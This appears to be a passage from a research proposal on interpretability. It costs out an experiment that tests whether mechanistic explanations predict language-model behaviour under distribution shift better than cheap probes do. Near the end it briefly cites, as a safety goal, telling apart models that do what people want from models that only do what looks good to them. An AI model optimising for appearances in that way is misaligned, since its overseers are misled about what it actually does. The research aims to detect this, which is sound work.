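Computing for the first stage would cost little. Gupta and colleagues usually needed between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor to train each model in their main set, and compiled models need no training. Researchers' time would be a larger expense. If two researchers needed a month for each explanation, the 20 behaviours would take 40 person-months. A trial with five behaviours would be cheaper, but its standard error would be about 6.8 points, so it could detect only a very large advantage. Researchers could also reuse published explanations, though they might already know how the model behaves under many of the shifts.

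Planted mechanisms and proofs currently work only for small models. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their models will not give accurate results on the largest ones. This is plausible but not certain, because their training left the models with unusually small gradients, which may put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. A method's success on a small model is also weak evidence that it will work on a large one. The proposed experiment therefore uses small models only to check the scoring, and the evidence for or against the claim comes from ordinary language models. Models with 8 billion parameters are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but Gurnee and colleagues show that researchers can explain at least some behaviours in a commercial model.

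Someone who has labelled examples of a known property should usually start with a probe, which takes little compute to train, and no result of this experiment would change that. The experiment would still be useful because it would show whether probes predict behaviour under shift as well as explanations do. If they did, developers would have less reason to produce explanations.

Probes help less when nobody has labelled the relevant cases or noticed the problem. A commenter on the post about SHIFT points out that inspecting latents can expose a misleading cue, whereas deleting words requires already knowing about the cue. The post urges researchers to move on from gender and profession to distinctions that matter for safety, such as whether a model does what people want or only what looks good to them. Both kinds of model often behave the same way on familiar prompts, so an explanation that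 could tell them apart would be more useful than another accurate classifier.
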